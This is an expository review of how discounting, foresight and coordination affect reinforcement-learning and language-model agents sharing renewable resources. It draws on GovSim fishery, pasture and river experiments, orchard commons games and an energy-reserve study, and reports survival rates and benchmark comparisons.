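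Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024), in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, studied agents that had to learn within a single lifetime. A lone agent started with a stock of 500 units of food that grew by 0.5% per step, or 2.5 units at first. It needed 2 units a step to survive and could take up to 5. One type of agent adjusted its behaviour after every step based on that step's reward. Even alone, it usually learned to take as much as possible, ran out of food and died. In earlier work, a lone agent that could start again after each death had learned to take moderate amounts after a few attempts.

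When Payne and colleagues gave these agents a memory of the last 25 observations, single agents often conserved the stock because they could respond to its decline before it was gone. In groups of ten with the same memory, agents lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. Memory helped with the delayed effect but did not remove the rivalry between agents. These agents are not a pure case of γ = 0, because their reward was the logarithm of their energy reserve, which includes food gathered earlier.

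### When a shorter planning horizon works better

A designer may also choose a short horizon because an agent with a poor model can do better by planning with a γ lower than γₑ, the discount factor used to judge its results. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) attributes this advantage to less overfitting, which means fitting a rule too closely to accidents in the data.

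At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal (ties aside), whatever the model predicts. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model, so an inaccurate model could lead a planner to more wrong policies. A task with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ, at least 256 of them could be optimal.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, when rewards are known and never negative, the loss from planning with the estimated model is, with probability at least 1−p, no larger than

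R·(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2SAΠ/p)/(2n)).

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data, so the best γ usually lies between 0 and γₑ.

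They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with γₑ = 0.99. With 5 to 50 short sequences of experience, the best planning γ averaged well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data.

In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) found that agents that saw their environment imperfectly often needed to explore more and give less weight to future rewards than agents that saw everything in order to reach good outcomes.

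Applying the result of Jiang and colleagues directly to a renewable resource would be risky. In their random tasks, each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so a bad choice would rarely have had permanent effects. In the orchard, an agent with a short horizon typically errs by picking the last apple in a patch, which cannot be undone within the episode. A planner with a poor model of regrowth may have good statistical reasons to lower its γ, but doing so may still destroy the resource.

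### Why foresight can reward attack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied the discount factor, γ, of two agents playing Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can temporarily remove a rival by hitting it twice with a beam. Agents with a higher γ used the beam more, although one might expect them to behave more peacefully.

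Leibo and colleagues think this is because an attack takes time now and benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. Suppose an attack takes five steps, in which the agent collects nothing, and then doubles its usual harvest for 25 steps. Measured in steps of normal harvest, the discounted loss is 4.9 and the discounted gain is 21.1 at γ = 0.99, compared with 3.4 and 1.6 at γ = 0.8. With these invented numbers, an attack is worthwhile above γ ≈ 0.87. A strictly myopic agent would never attack, since it would collect nothing on the first step.

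When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents learned to leave each other alone at every γ. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

In Gathering, an apple comes back after a fixed time no matter how many others the agents have taken, so overharvesting is impossible and the game does not test depletion. The experiment shows only that patience can make agents more hostile. In the commons game, however, hostility allowed the apples to recover. A more farsighted group might therefore conserve more of a resource by fighting over it, although Leibo and colleagues did not test this.

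In other games, foresight favours cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents based on language models in a donation game, where one agent can give up some of its own payoff to help another and others hear about it. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor γ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. In both games, a higher γ favours the investment that the rules make profitable, which is building a reputation in the donation game and removing a rival in Gathering.

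### Bringing the cost forward

If agents have trouble learning from delayed harms, a designer can give them an earlier signal. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used inequity aversion for this, a dislike of unequal rewards that economists had already used to explain human cooperation. Five agents played Harvest, a version of the commons game in which the beam imposed a fine. An agent that hit another with it lost 1, and the agent it hit lost 50.

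Each agent i learned from a modified reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ − (a/4)·Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (b/4)·Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the ordinary reward, e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older ones gradually fade, and the sums cover the four other agents. The first penalty models envy of those who are ahead, and the second models guilt towards those who are behind. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. An envious agent then loses 1.25 per step for each point by which one other agent is ahead. Fining the agent that is ahead reduces the envious agent's reward by 1 and removes the gap immediately.

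An agent that overharvests earns more reward than the others long before the apples run out. Envious agents therefore have a reason to fine it at once, and it learns from the fines to hold back. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system". One envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, which ordinary agents failed to do. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it.

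They also tested whether timing was responsible by giving the agents the same kind of signal after a delay. Effective policing then did not develop. This is good evidence that the original agents struggled partly because they had difficulty connecting actions with late consequences.

One drawback of the method is that the agents lost much of their gains to fines. The signal also responds to inequality rather than to the state of the orchard, so five agents that strip it at the same pace would incur no penalty for envy or guilt. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, objected that the signal relies on rewards already received. They based their own on discounted future returns and made it depend on both fairness and the other agents' gains. In two games, including Harvest, their agents collected more in total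 and shared it more equally than ordinary or inequity-averse agents.

Another option is to give each agent a share of its neighbours' rewards, which addresses rivalry instead of delay. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, did this with four agents that controlled valves on a shared water supply. Under most of the designs they compared, the agents still settled into using the water inefficiently. With one design, in which neighbours also exchanged learned messages, cooperation became the best choice for each agent as well as for the group.

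Caftory and colleagues relied even more on learning. Their program compared whole episodes by a chosen measure, such as the total harvest, and trained a second network to predict rewards with a higher total for the better episode. The agents then learned from these predicted rewards instead of from the apples. With this change, PPO agents that had kept depleting the apples began to harvest sustainably, with γ still at 0.99.

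In one version, the second network gave a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it, although nobody had programmed the regrowth rule into it. This in effect deducts part of the user cost from the agent's reward when it picks the apple. A second version also restored the harvest, but its predicted rewards showed no clear difference between isolated and clustered apples, so it is less clear how that version worked. Both versions require somebody who can score a finished episode, and therefore require that some episodes have already ended badly.

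## Language models sharing a fishery, a pasture and a river: not foreseeing the effect of one's harvest

The orchard agents had to discover regrowth by trial and error. A language model can read the growth rule in its instructions, so testing language models comes closer to ruling out ignorance of how the resource regrows. Piatti and colleagues built such a test in 2024, the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim). The small lake in the first section uses its growth rule. The instructions explained regrowth and told each agent to maximise its long-run income, but most of the models they tried emptied the resource in the first month or soon after.

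### How the simulation works

Five copies of one language model play five fishers on the small lake, which starts full. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, ton by ton. It then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months.

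Two other versions use the same arithmetic in different settings. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water.

The rules require each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months" and include a worked example of regrowth, but they omit the twelve-month limit. An agent that follows them should therefore give later catches a lot of weight, and it doesn't know of a last month in which emptying the lake would make sense.

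Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total harvest that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's:

f(t) = max{x : g·(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

Here h(t) is the stock and g is the growth multiplier, which is 2, so the threshold is half the stock. In a full lake it is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Harvesting at the threshold maintains the current stock, which may not be the best one. If the lake has fallen to 60 tons, it stays at 60 for as long as the group takes 30 tons a month, but it refills if the group takes only 10 tons for one month.

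The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months.

### What the 2024 models did

GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3% (8 of 15 runs). It kept the fishery going in all five runs, the pasture in one and the river in two. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo 40%. Most of the other models did not last twelve months in any run, and many took everything in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk. These models have since been superseded, but the way they failed is still informative.

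Discussion reduced the share of the four best models' harvests that were above the sustainable level from about 45% to about 24%. Its effect on survival was much weaker. Groups that couldn't talk lasted about one month less on average, which could be due to chance. In the fishery, GPT-4o lasted twelve months either way, although its share of excessive harvests rose from under 1% to 32% without discussion.

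In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined. The newcomer's instructions were to make money and not to care whether the lake had fish in the future. Survival fell to 33.3%. All five fishery groups survived, so the whole drop came from the pasture and the river, where no group did. Because the drop amounts to three runs out of fifteen, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

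The newcomer's instructions describe a myopic agent almost exactly, but it doesn't behave like one. An agent with γ = 0 would ask for all the fish, and one such request empties the lake. In the example Piatti and colleagues show, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and less after the others had talked to it, so telling a language model to ignore the future evidently doesn't give it a discount factor of zero.

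### Did the models fail to look ahead?

Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their harvests on the group. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats this diagnosis. It also describes 2025 work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a common pool better than myopic agents did.

The main evidence comes from four tests outside the game. In the first, a model had to predict next month's stock if everyone took a given amount. In the second, it chose its own harvest with nobody to talk to. In the third, it calculated the largest harvest per person that would keep the stock from shrinking, assuming that everyone took the same amount. In the fourth, it did the same calculation without that assumption.

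Models that did well on these tests also lasted longer in the game. Scores on the first test accounted for 69% of the variation in survival time between models, and scores on the two calculations accounted for 76% and 82%. The figure for choosing a harvest was 92%, but that question is almost the same as the one agents answer in the first month of the game, so it does little to explain why they fail. The other three figures support the diagnosis, but they are hard to interpret because larger models did better on most things, so an unrelated skill might also have predicted survival.

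Some models don't fit the diagnosis, because they could do the relevant calculation when asked but weren't asked to do it during the game. In the pasture, Llama-3-70B predicted next month's grass correctly 76% of the time and calculated the sustainable harvest correctly 97% of the time. When asked only how many sheep it would send, it never chose a sustainable number. Claude 3 Opus calculated the river's threshold correctly in every question but ruined the river in the first month of every run.

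An agent with γ = 0 would also be expected to take more than the harvest it knows to be sustainable. But *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a different mistake can produce the same behaviour. The study examined first-round requests in the pasture by agents based on a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B. With two simple prompts, many agents reasoned that half the grass would grow back to full capacity, so each asked for half. They had predicted the regrowth correctly but hadn't accounted for the other four agents' harvests. Half is the right harvest for a single user, but five such requests add up to 250 hectares in a pasture of 100.

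Under two other prompts, the agents had to predict what the others would do. Many expected heavy grazing and took more before the others could. This is the self-confirming expectation described in the first section, and more patience would not prevent it.

### A hint that ends most collapses

Piatti and colleagues tried to make the consequences more obvious with universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of asking about any action, "What if everybody does that?" They added one sentence to each agent's memory. When the lake is full, it states that the fish population will shrink next month if everyone catches more than 10 tons. The program recalculates the number every month.

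With this sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent harvested 29 more units. GPT-4o's survival rate rose from 53.3% to 100%.

The hint could have worked by helping the models foresee the effect of their harvest, by giving them a norm, or by simply telling them the answer. A norm alone can't explain the results. Without the hint, GPT-4o already kept the fish from running out, but it was too cautious and caught only 71 tons per agent out of a possible 120. With the hint it caught 117. A correct number would have led it to fish more, whereas an appeal to restraint would hardly have done so.

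The number was not new to every model, however. The table compares two models that never survived without the hint.

| Model and resource | Calculated the sustainable harvest correctly when asked | Survival rate without the hint | Survival rate with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B, river | 97% | 0% | 100% |
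| Claude 3 Haiku, fishery | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, pasture | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, river | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku could rarely find the number, so the hint supplied it. Llama-3-70B could find the number on its own, so the hint probably worked by prompting the model to consider the calculation when it chose its harvest. The hint may also have served as a quota that each agent assumed the others were following, which is useful in the first month, before they have spoken. Neither explanation accounts for the failures in the last column.

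The hint is also a rough test for myopia. It mentions only what happens next month, which a strictly myopic agent would ignore. Most models took less after reading it. This is fairly good evidence that they gave later harvests some weight, though a model might also have treated the number as an instruction.

Yuan and colleagues left the hint out of their version because it gives agents the reasoning the test is meant to elicit. A better experiment would separate the parts of the hint. One group could get only the number, another only the consequence, and a third only the question of what would happen if everybody did the same.

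### Repeating the experiment, and turning it upside down

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with most of the original models, running each setting three times. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. The researchers also reproduced the effect of the hint, including the increase in GPT-4o's catch, from 71 tons to 116.

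Among the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months and caught 119.4 tons per agent, almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini managed the lake perfectly with the hint but emptied it in the first month without it. In every run without the hint, each agent caught exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. The agents had apparently tried to divide the fish fairly but overlooked the need to leave some in the lake.

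GPT-4o-mini agents overfish before they can talk, so the survival of a mixed group depends heavily on how many of them it contains. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10, a group of five with one GPT-4o-mini leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the others have time to persuade it to take less. A group with four leaves only 10 tons. In the experiment, groups with one GPT-4o-mini and four DeepSeek-V3 agents always survived, groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in one run out of three, and groups with three or four never did. GPT-4-turbo agents were less effective partners, and groups with four of them and one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average.

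Curvo and colleagues also tested a game in which five housemates had to remove accumulating trash, at some personal sacrifice, before the house became unlivable. Surprisingly, most of the models that had ruined the fishery kept the house livable for twelve months. Curvo and colleagues describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. They suggest that the models are averse to losses or learned from human text that people take turns at chores; the agents did sometimes discuss a rota.

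A model might also fail in the fishery and pass in the house simply because it tends to name large numbers, which are greedy in the first game and helpful in the second. It wouldn't need to look ahead in either. In any case, passing in the house doesn't show that a model can foresee the effect of a harvest, nor does failing in the fishery show that it gives the future no weight.

### How newer models do

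The closest recent counterpart to the 2024 survival rates is in Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In a standard lake with the usual discussion, the fish lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, compared with an average of 20% across all the models in the 2024 fishery.

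The two figures aren't strictly comparable. In Rehm's version, each agent needs 7 tons a round and drops out for good when its catch and savings can't cover that. This gives the agents a reason to keep some fish, but it also adds a way to fail. The fish lasted with nobody starving in only 52.5% of runs. The eight models are also smaller or older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

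Other recent results are harder to compare. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with GPT-4.1 and three other models, but combines the measures into a single weighted score. When Yuan and colleagues removed all discussion and switched off extended thinking, Qwen3.5-35B with an ordinary prompt kept the resource alive for an average of only 26.5% of the twelve rounds. This figure is a share of rounds, so it can't be compared with the 53.3% from 2024, which is a share of runs. It does show that a 2026 model can still fail badly without discussion or extended thinking.

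### Elected leaders and home-made laws

In the original game, agents choose their first harvest before anyone has spoken. In the version Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive first each propose a harvesting policy, and the other agents elect one candidate as leader. Everyone then harvests in private, so the leader can't enforce the policy. Across several strong models, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more in total.

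The stock in these runs multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3 each round. At a factor of 3 the group can take two thirds of the stock without shrinking it, and at 1 it can take nothing, so no agent could calculate a safe harvest exactly, however far ahead it looked. A shared policy may be especially useful in that situation. Some of the benefit may come from agreeing on a plan before the first harvest, or from the personalities, since voters mostly chose leaders instructed to favour the group.

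Rehm let the agents write their own laws as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the game and vote on them. In the standard lake, this raised the share of runs in which the fish lasted from 72.5% to 85%, and the share in which the fish lasted and nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%. The second gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In Rehm's hardest setting, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can yield only 28 tons a round, while five agents need 35. This adds a cause of depletion unrelated to patience, knowledge or rivalry, since even a perfect planner couldn't feed all five from the lake for long. Four agents would need exactly 28 tons. The agents often drafted laws to remove a member but then voted them down. The group reached the end without starvation in only 2.5% of runs.

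Letting the models reason at length raised that figure to 27.5%, and every successful group then shrank its membership. A starting treasury of 100 tons also raised it to 27.5%, but nearly all the successful groups then kept all five members and shared out the reserve.

One result does look like discounting. When a law would remove a named agent at once, 8% of votes favoured it. When the removal would happen only in a future crisis and the ballot named nobody, 55% did. Naming the future victim lowered support to 33%, still far above 8%, so the delay itself increased support. The agents may have given less weight to a later harm. Or they may have expected that the crisis would never come, in which case the vote isn't evidence of time preference.

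### Two ways to empty the lake in a long game

Yuan and colleagues devised a prompt that, unlike the ones above, keeps agents from overlooking their neighbours. Before choosing a harvest, each agent has to write down whether the others are using the same resource and whether what it takes is no longer available to them. When Qwen3.5-35B agents were given this prompt, the resource lasted for an average of 85.2% of the twelve rounds, still without any discussion between them. Yuan and colleagues then extended the game to 120 rounds, and the agents knew which round would be the last. The resource collapsed in all three versions, for two different reasons.

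In the fishery, the agents kept the lake full for almost the whole game and emptied it in the final rounds. Yuan and colleagues call this the optimal way to finish, and it is optimal for the group, as it was for the fisher in the first section whose licence was about to run out.

Waiting until the end is less clearly best for each agent separately. In the next-to-last round, an agent whose neighbours take 10 tons each can grab the other 60. If it holds back, it gets 10 tons now and can expect about 20 in the final scramble. A purely selfish agent would therefore grab the 60. Its neighbours would foresee this and grab a round earlier, and by the same reasoning cooperation would unravel back to the first round. The agents in the fishery behaved more like a single owner than like five selfish agents.

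Half the pasture runs had ended by round 12, and half the river runs by round 28. In ordinary rounds, the agents shared out the sustainable half of the resource, 10 units each when it was full. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole resource by five, although no final round was near enough to justify this. GPT-4o-mini seems to have made the same mistake on the lake, but these agents had divided the correct amount for many rounds first. If the mistake happens in round 12 with a full resource, the group gains 50 units at once and gives up 5,450 later.

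One mistake ends the game because the resource does not recover from collapse. With a resource that did recover, being right 97% of the time would be a good record. If the chance of a mistake is the same in every round, the pasture groups made one in about 5.6% of rounds and the river groups in about 2.4%. These rates would also produce average survival of about 74% and 88% in the twelve-round game, close to the 72% and 84.5% that Yuan and colleagues measured. To have an even chance of lasting 120 rounds, a group would have to make a mistake in fewer than 0.6% of them.

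A strictly myopic agent (γ = 0) would have taken everything in round 1, so the many careful rounds before each collapse are evidence against strict myopia. But harvests alone often can't show whether an agent undervalues the future or miscalculates. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate what a model values from how well it decides. The model plays games of one to five rounds, including one with a resource that regrows and can collapse, against a scripted partner whose rule is stated in the prompt. The value of each possible harvest can then be calculated without guessing what the partner will do. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) instead calculates how users with different discount factors would behave and compares the models with them.

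## Language models sharing an energy reserve: behaviour that resembles impatience

The designer of a reinforcement learner sets its discount factor (γ), but nobody sets one for a language model. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had language models share an energy reserve, then compared their behaviour with that calculated for users with known discount factors. All three models drained the reserve once energy became scarce, much as self-interested users with γ = 0.90 would. But users with γ = 0 would have drained it just as fast, and so would patient users who ignored regrowth.

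### How the reserve works

Four copies of one model each play a household that produces some of its own electricity. Each round is a day and a night. During the day, a household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy, which it can store in its own battery or add to the shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, of which it can switch off up to 3. Its battery covers what it can, and the household may request the rest from the reserve. A household that stores all its surplus therefore needs another 2.75 kWh a night, or 11 kWh for all four. In the first round the four need only 1 kWh in total, because the batteries start with some charge. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call fallback energy, from the grid at a high price.

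The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills along a logistic curve, like a fish stock and unlike a real battery, so regrowth peaks at 30 kWh. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear down its capacity slightly.

Each agent has instructions to keep its own household supplied throughout the run and to limit both fallback energy and switching off. The instructions include a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its future capacity, but no request to preserve it or to cooperate. Unlike the agents in GovSim, these agents cannot talk to each other, and each sees only the current state of the reserve and its own household. They aren't told that a run lasts 24 rounds.

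The experimenters control scarcity through the demand-to-yield ratio:

ρ = total demand on the reserve / peak regrowth

Demand stays at 11 kWh a round, and only the growth rate changes. At ρ = 0.8 the households can take everything they need indefinitely. At ρ = 1.0 demand equals peak regrowth, and above that at least one household has to take less than it needs. The shortfall at ρ = 1.2 is still small, at 1.83 kWh a round, or less than half a kWh per household.

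To measure overexploitation, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the reserve gap:

gap = (1/T)·Σ max(0, Mₜ − Sₜ)/Mₜ

Here T is the number of rounds, Sₜ is the reserve at the end of round t, and Mₜ is half the current capacity, the level at which regrowth is greatest. A round counts as 0 if it ends with the reserve at or above Mₜ and as 1 if it ends with the reserve empty. If it ends with 15 kWh when Mₜ is 30 kWh, it counts as 0.5.

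| ρ | Peak regrowth (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Each gap is an average over ten runs. Within each model family, every run at ρ = 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at ρ = 1.0, so the change at the threshold is not noise.

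At ρ = 1.2, the reserve fell to 0.5 kWh or less in 29 of the 30 runs. On average, this happened in about round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. An empty reserve does not regrow, and no group rebuilt it from its own surplus. In every model family, households used more than 93% of their fallback energy in the second half of the run, so the households that had drained the reserve also faced the shortage.

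The amount of fallback energy bought from the grid understates the loss. After Grok's groups exhausted their reserve, they were short by roughly 107 kWh over the remaining rounds, but they bought only about 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run. They must have covered most of the shortage by switching things off. Much smaller cuts, made earlier, would have kept the reserve going.

### What planners and self-interested users would do

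Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks under the same physical rules. In both, each kWh of fallback energy adds 1 to a household's cost and each kWh switched off adds ½. In the first, a planner picks one policy for all four households to minimise their combined discounted cost. In the second, each household minimises only its own discounted cost, given what the others do. Here a computer search looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no household can do much better by changing only its own policy.

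When the planner is in charge, the gap is zero in all four conditions at every discount factor (γ) tested, from 0.90 to 0.99. The self-interested households also have a gap of zero at ρ = 0.8 and 1.0, but under scarcity their gap depends on γ.

| Discount factor γ | Gap at ρ = 1.1 | Gap at ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
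| 0.94 and above | 0 | 0 |

In the benchmark, self-interested households preserve the reserve when γ is 0.94 or more. They deplete it only when they give later rounds too little weight, so self-interest alone is not enough to explain why the models drained it.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold lies where it does. Suppose ρ = 1.2 and three of the households always request everything they need. If the fourth does the same, the reserve runs out in round 14, and from then on the fourth household has to buy 2.75 kWh a round at a cost of 2.75. If it instead switches off slightly more than 2 kWh every round from the start, the reserve lasts, and the household's cost is slightly more than 1 a round. The second option costs less when γ is above about 0.93. A sufficiently patient household therefore gains by saving the reserve even if no other household helps, whereas a lake user who expected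 the others to take everything had no reason to hold back.

However, this result depends on the benchmark's assumption that households choose fixed fractions for contributing, requesting and switching off, and never change them. A household that planned to switch nothing off therefore keeps buying grid energy at full price after the reserve runs dry. If it could change its policy, it would switch off flexible demand at that point, as the models evidently did, and halve its loss to about 1.4 a round. Saving the reserve on its own would then be worthwhile for a household only if γ were above roughly 0.96. At γ = 0.95, households that could adapt might therefore let the reserve run dry if each expected the others to drain it.

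So the claim that self-interest is insufficient holds for very patient users, but it is less secure at γ = 0.95, the value that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat as standard. They acknowledge that their search covers only fixed policies and does not guarantee an equilibrium among policies that respond to the state of the reserve. When γ is between about 0.94 and 0.96, the outcome may depend on what the households expect of each other, and these agents had no way to make agreements.

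### The match at γ = 0.90

Grok's gaps of 0.355 and 0.576 are very close to the 0.356 and 0.582 of self-interested households with γ = 0.90. Gemini's gaps fall between those of households with γ = 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's fall between those of households with γ = 0.91 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave "like impatient optimisers", judged by the level of the reserve. They add that the comparison doesn't estimate an internal discount factor.

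That caution is justified, because a much simpler rule gives the same numbers. Suppose every household stores all its surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and requests whatever else it needs. The experiment's published equations and settings then give gaps of 0, 0, 0.356 and 0.582 in the four conditions, the same as at γ = 0.90. Benchmark households at 0.90 have therefore already stopped conserving energy. Making them less patient can't increase the gap, since a household may not request more than it needs.

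A fully myopic household would also follow this rule, because holding back would leave it worse off tonight and it gives no weight to what comes later. When the reserve is empty, it switches off flexible demand because that costs half as much as grid energy. Grok's results are therefore compatible with any γ from 0 to about 0.90. Its requests also fit the rule, averaging the predicted 1.11 times peak regrowth over the first twelve rounds at ρ = 1.2. GPT requested slightly less (1.04 times). Gemini requested more (1.48 times), so its agents must have been doing something else, perhaps putting surplus into the reserve by day and drawing it out again at night.

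The conditions without scarcity don't distinguish between these possibilities. The agents don't drain a plentiful reserve needlessly, but a myopic household wouldn't either, because at ρ = 1.0 or below it can take all it needs for 24 rounds without pushing the reserve below half.

In a more informative condition, the experimenters raised the growth rate to 0.90 and total demand to 16.2 kWh, which keeps ρ at 1.2 but makes everything happen faster. Self-interested households with γ = 0.90 do much better here, with a gap of 0.193, probably because the reserve would otherwise run dry sooner and they give more weight to a nearer loss. The models did worse than before, with gaps of 0.630 for both GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok. If the extra demand falls equally on the four households, the simple rule gives a gap of about 0.72.

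A discount factor (γ) of about 0.9 does not easily explain the models' behaviour in this condition. GPT would need a discount factor above 0.91 to match its gaps in the main conditions, but below 0.90 to match its behaviour here. A simpler explanation for Grok is that it took what it needed every night and paid little or no attention to the reserve. It could have done so because it gave the future no weight or because it did not think about the future.

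### Other reasons to drain the reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list limited planning, partial understanding of renewal and failure to coordinate as explanations that would look the same in their data. Partial understanding seems especially likely, because the agents' prompt states that more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full, but leaves out that the inflow also shrinks to zero as the reserve empties. A reader could easily conclude that an emptier reserve always refills faster.

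Early experience would support that mistake. At ρ = 1.2, households that take all they need see the reserve rise to about 38 kWh in the first round and then decline. As it falls from 38 to 30 kWh, the daily inflow grows from 8.5 to 9.2 kWh. The inflow shrinks only when the reserve drops below 30 kWh, to about 7 kWh when 15 are left and less than 3 when 5 are left. The prompt gives the agent the expected inflow for the current day but no earlier figures, so the agent cannot see the trend. A perfectly patient agent with this false belief would have little reason to hold back, apart from the warning about lost capacity. Rerunning the experiment with the full growth rule in the prompt would be an easy way to find out how much this matters.

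The agents' apparent impatience may also come from not knowing when the run will end. The benchmark households expect to go on for ever, while the agents know that the run will end at some point. This uncertainty works like discounting, as it does for the fisher who might lose a licence. An agent that cares equally about every round, but thinks that any round could be the last and expects 24 on average, should behave as if γ were about 0.96.

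The short run doesn't in itself make depletion sensible. If everyone takes what they need at ρ = 1.2, the group falls about 110 kWh short between round 14 and the end. Cutting use by about 20 kWh in total during the middle rounds would have made the reserve last until round 24, even if the group then left it empty. The agents also weren't using up the reserve before a known deadline, because the decline began early and was gradual.

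The effect of more reasoning differed greatly between models. At ρ = 1.2, high reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The reserve, the instructions and the agents' objective stayed the same, so a fixed preference for the present poorly explains Gemini's original result. Its agents more likely failed to work out the consequences when they reasoned briefly. For GPT and Grok, either the extra reasoning didn't reveal the problem or the agents didn't act on it, and the published results don't show which.

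GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are also small, inexpensive models in their families. The experiment therefore gives little indication of what the strongest models of late 2026 would do, especially since one of the small models improved so much when it reasoned for longer.

### Asking models about money now or later

Researchers can also try to measure a model's time preference directly, by offering it a choice between money now and money later. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) compared $1,000 now with sums between $500 and $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, for example, money a year away counts half as much as money now.

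GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay t has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means less patience. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas a constant γ reduces it by the same percentage in every period. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't establish that, since a hyperbolic curve with a large k gives delayed rewards little weight. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

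*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people, based on a standard questionnaire for people. The questionnaire measures delays in days, and a round of the energy experiment is one day, so the figures allow a rough comparison. A loss 14 days away keeps about 93% of its weight at k = 0.005, about 85% at the human rate, and only 23% at γ = 0.90.

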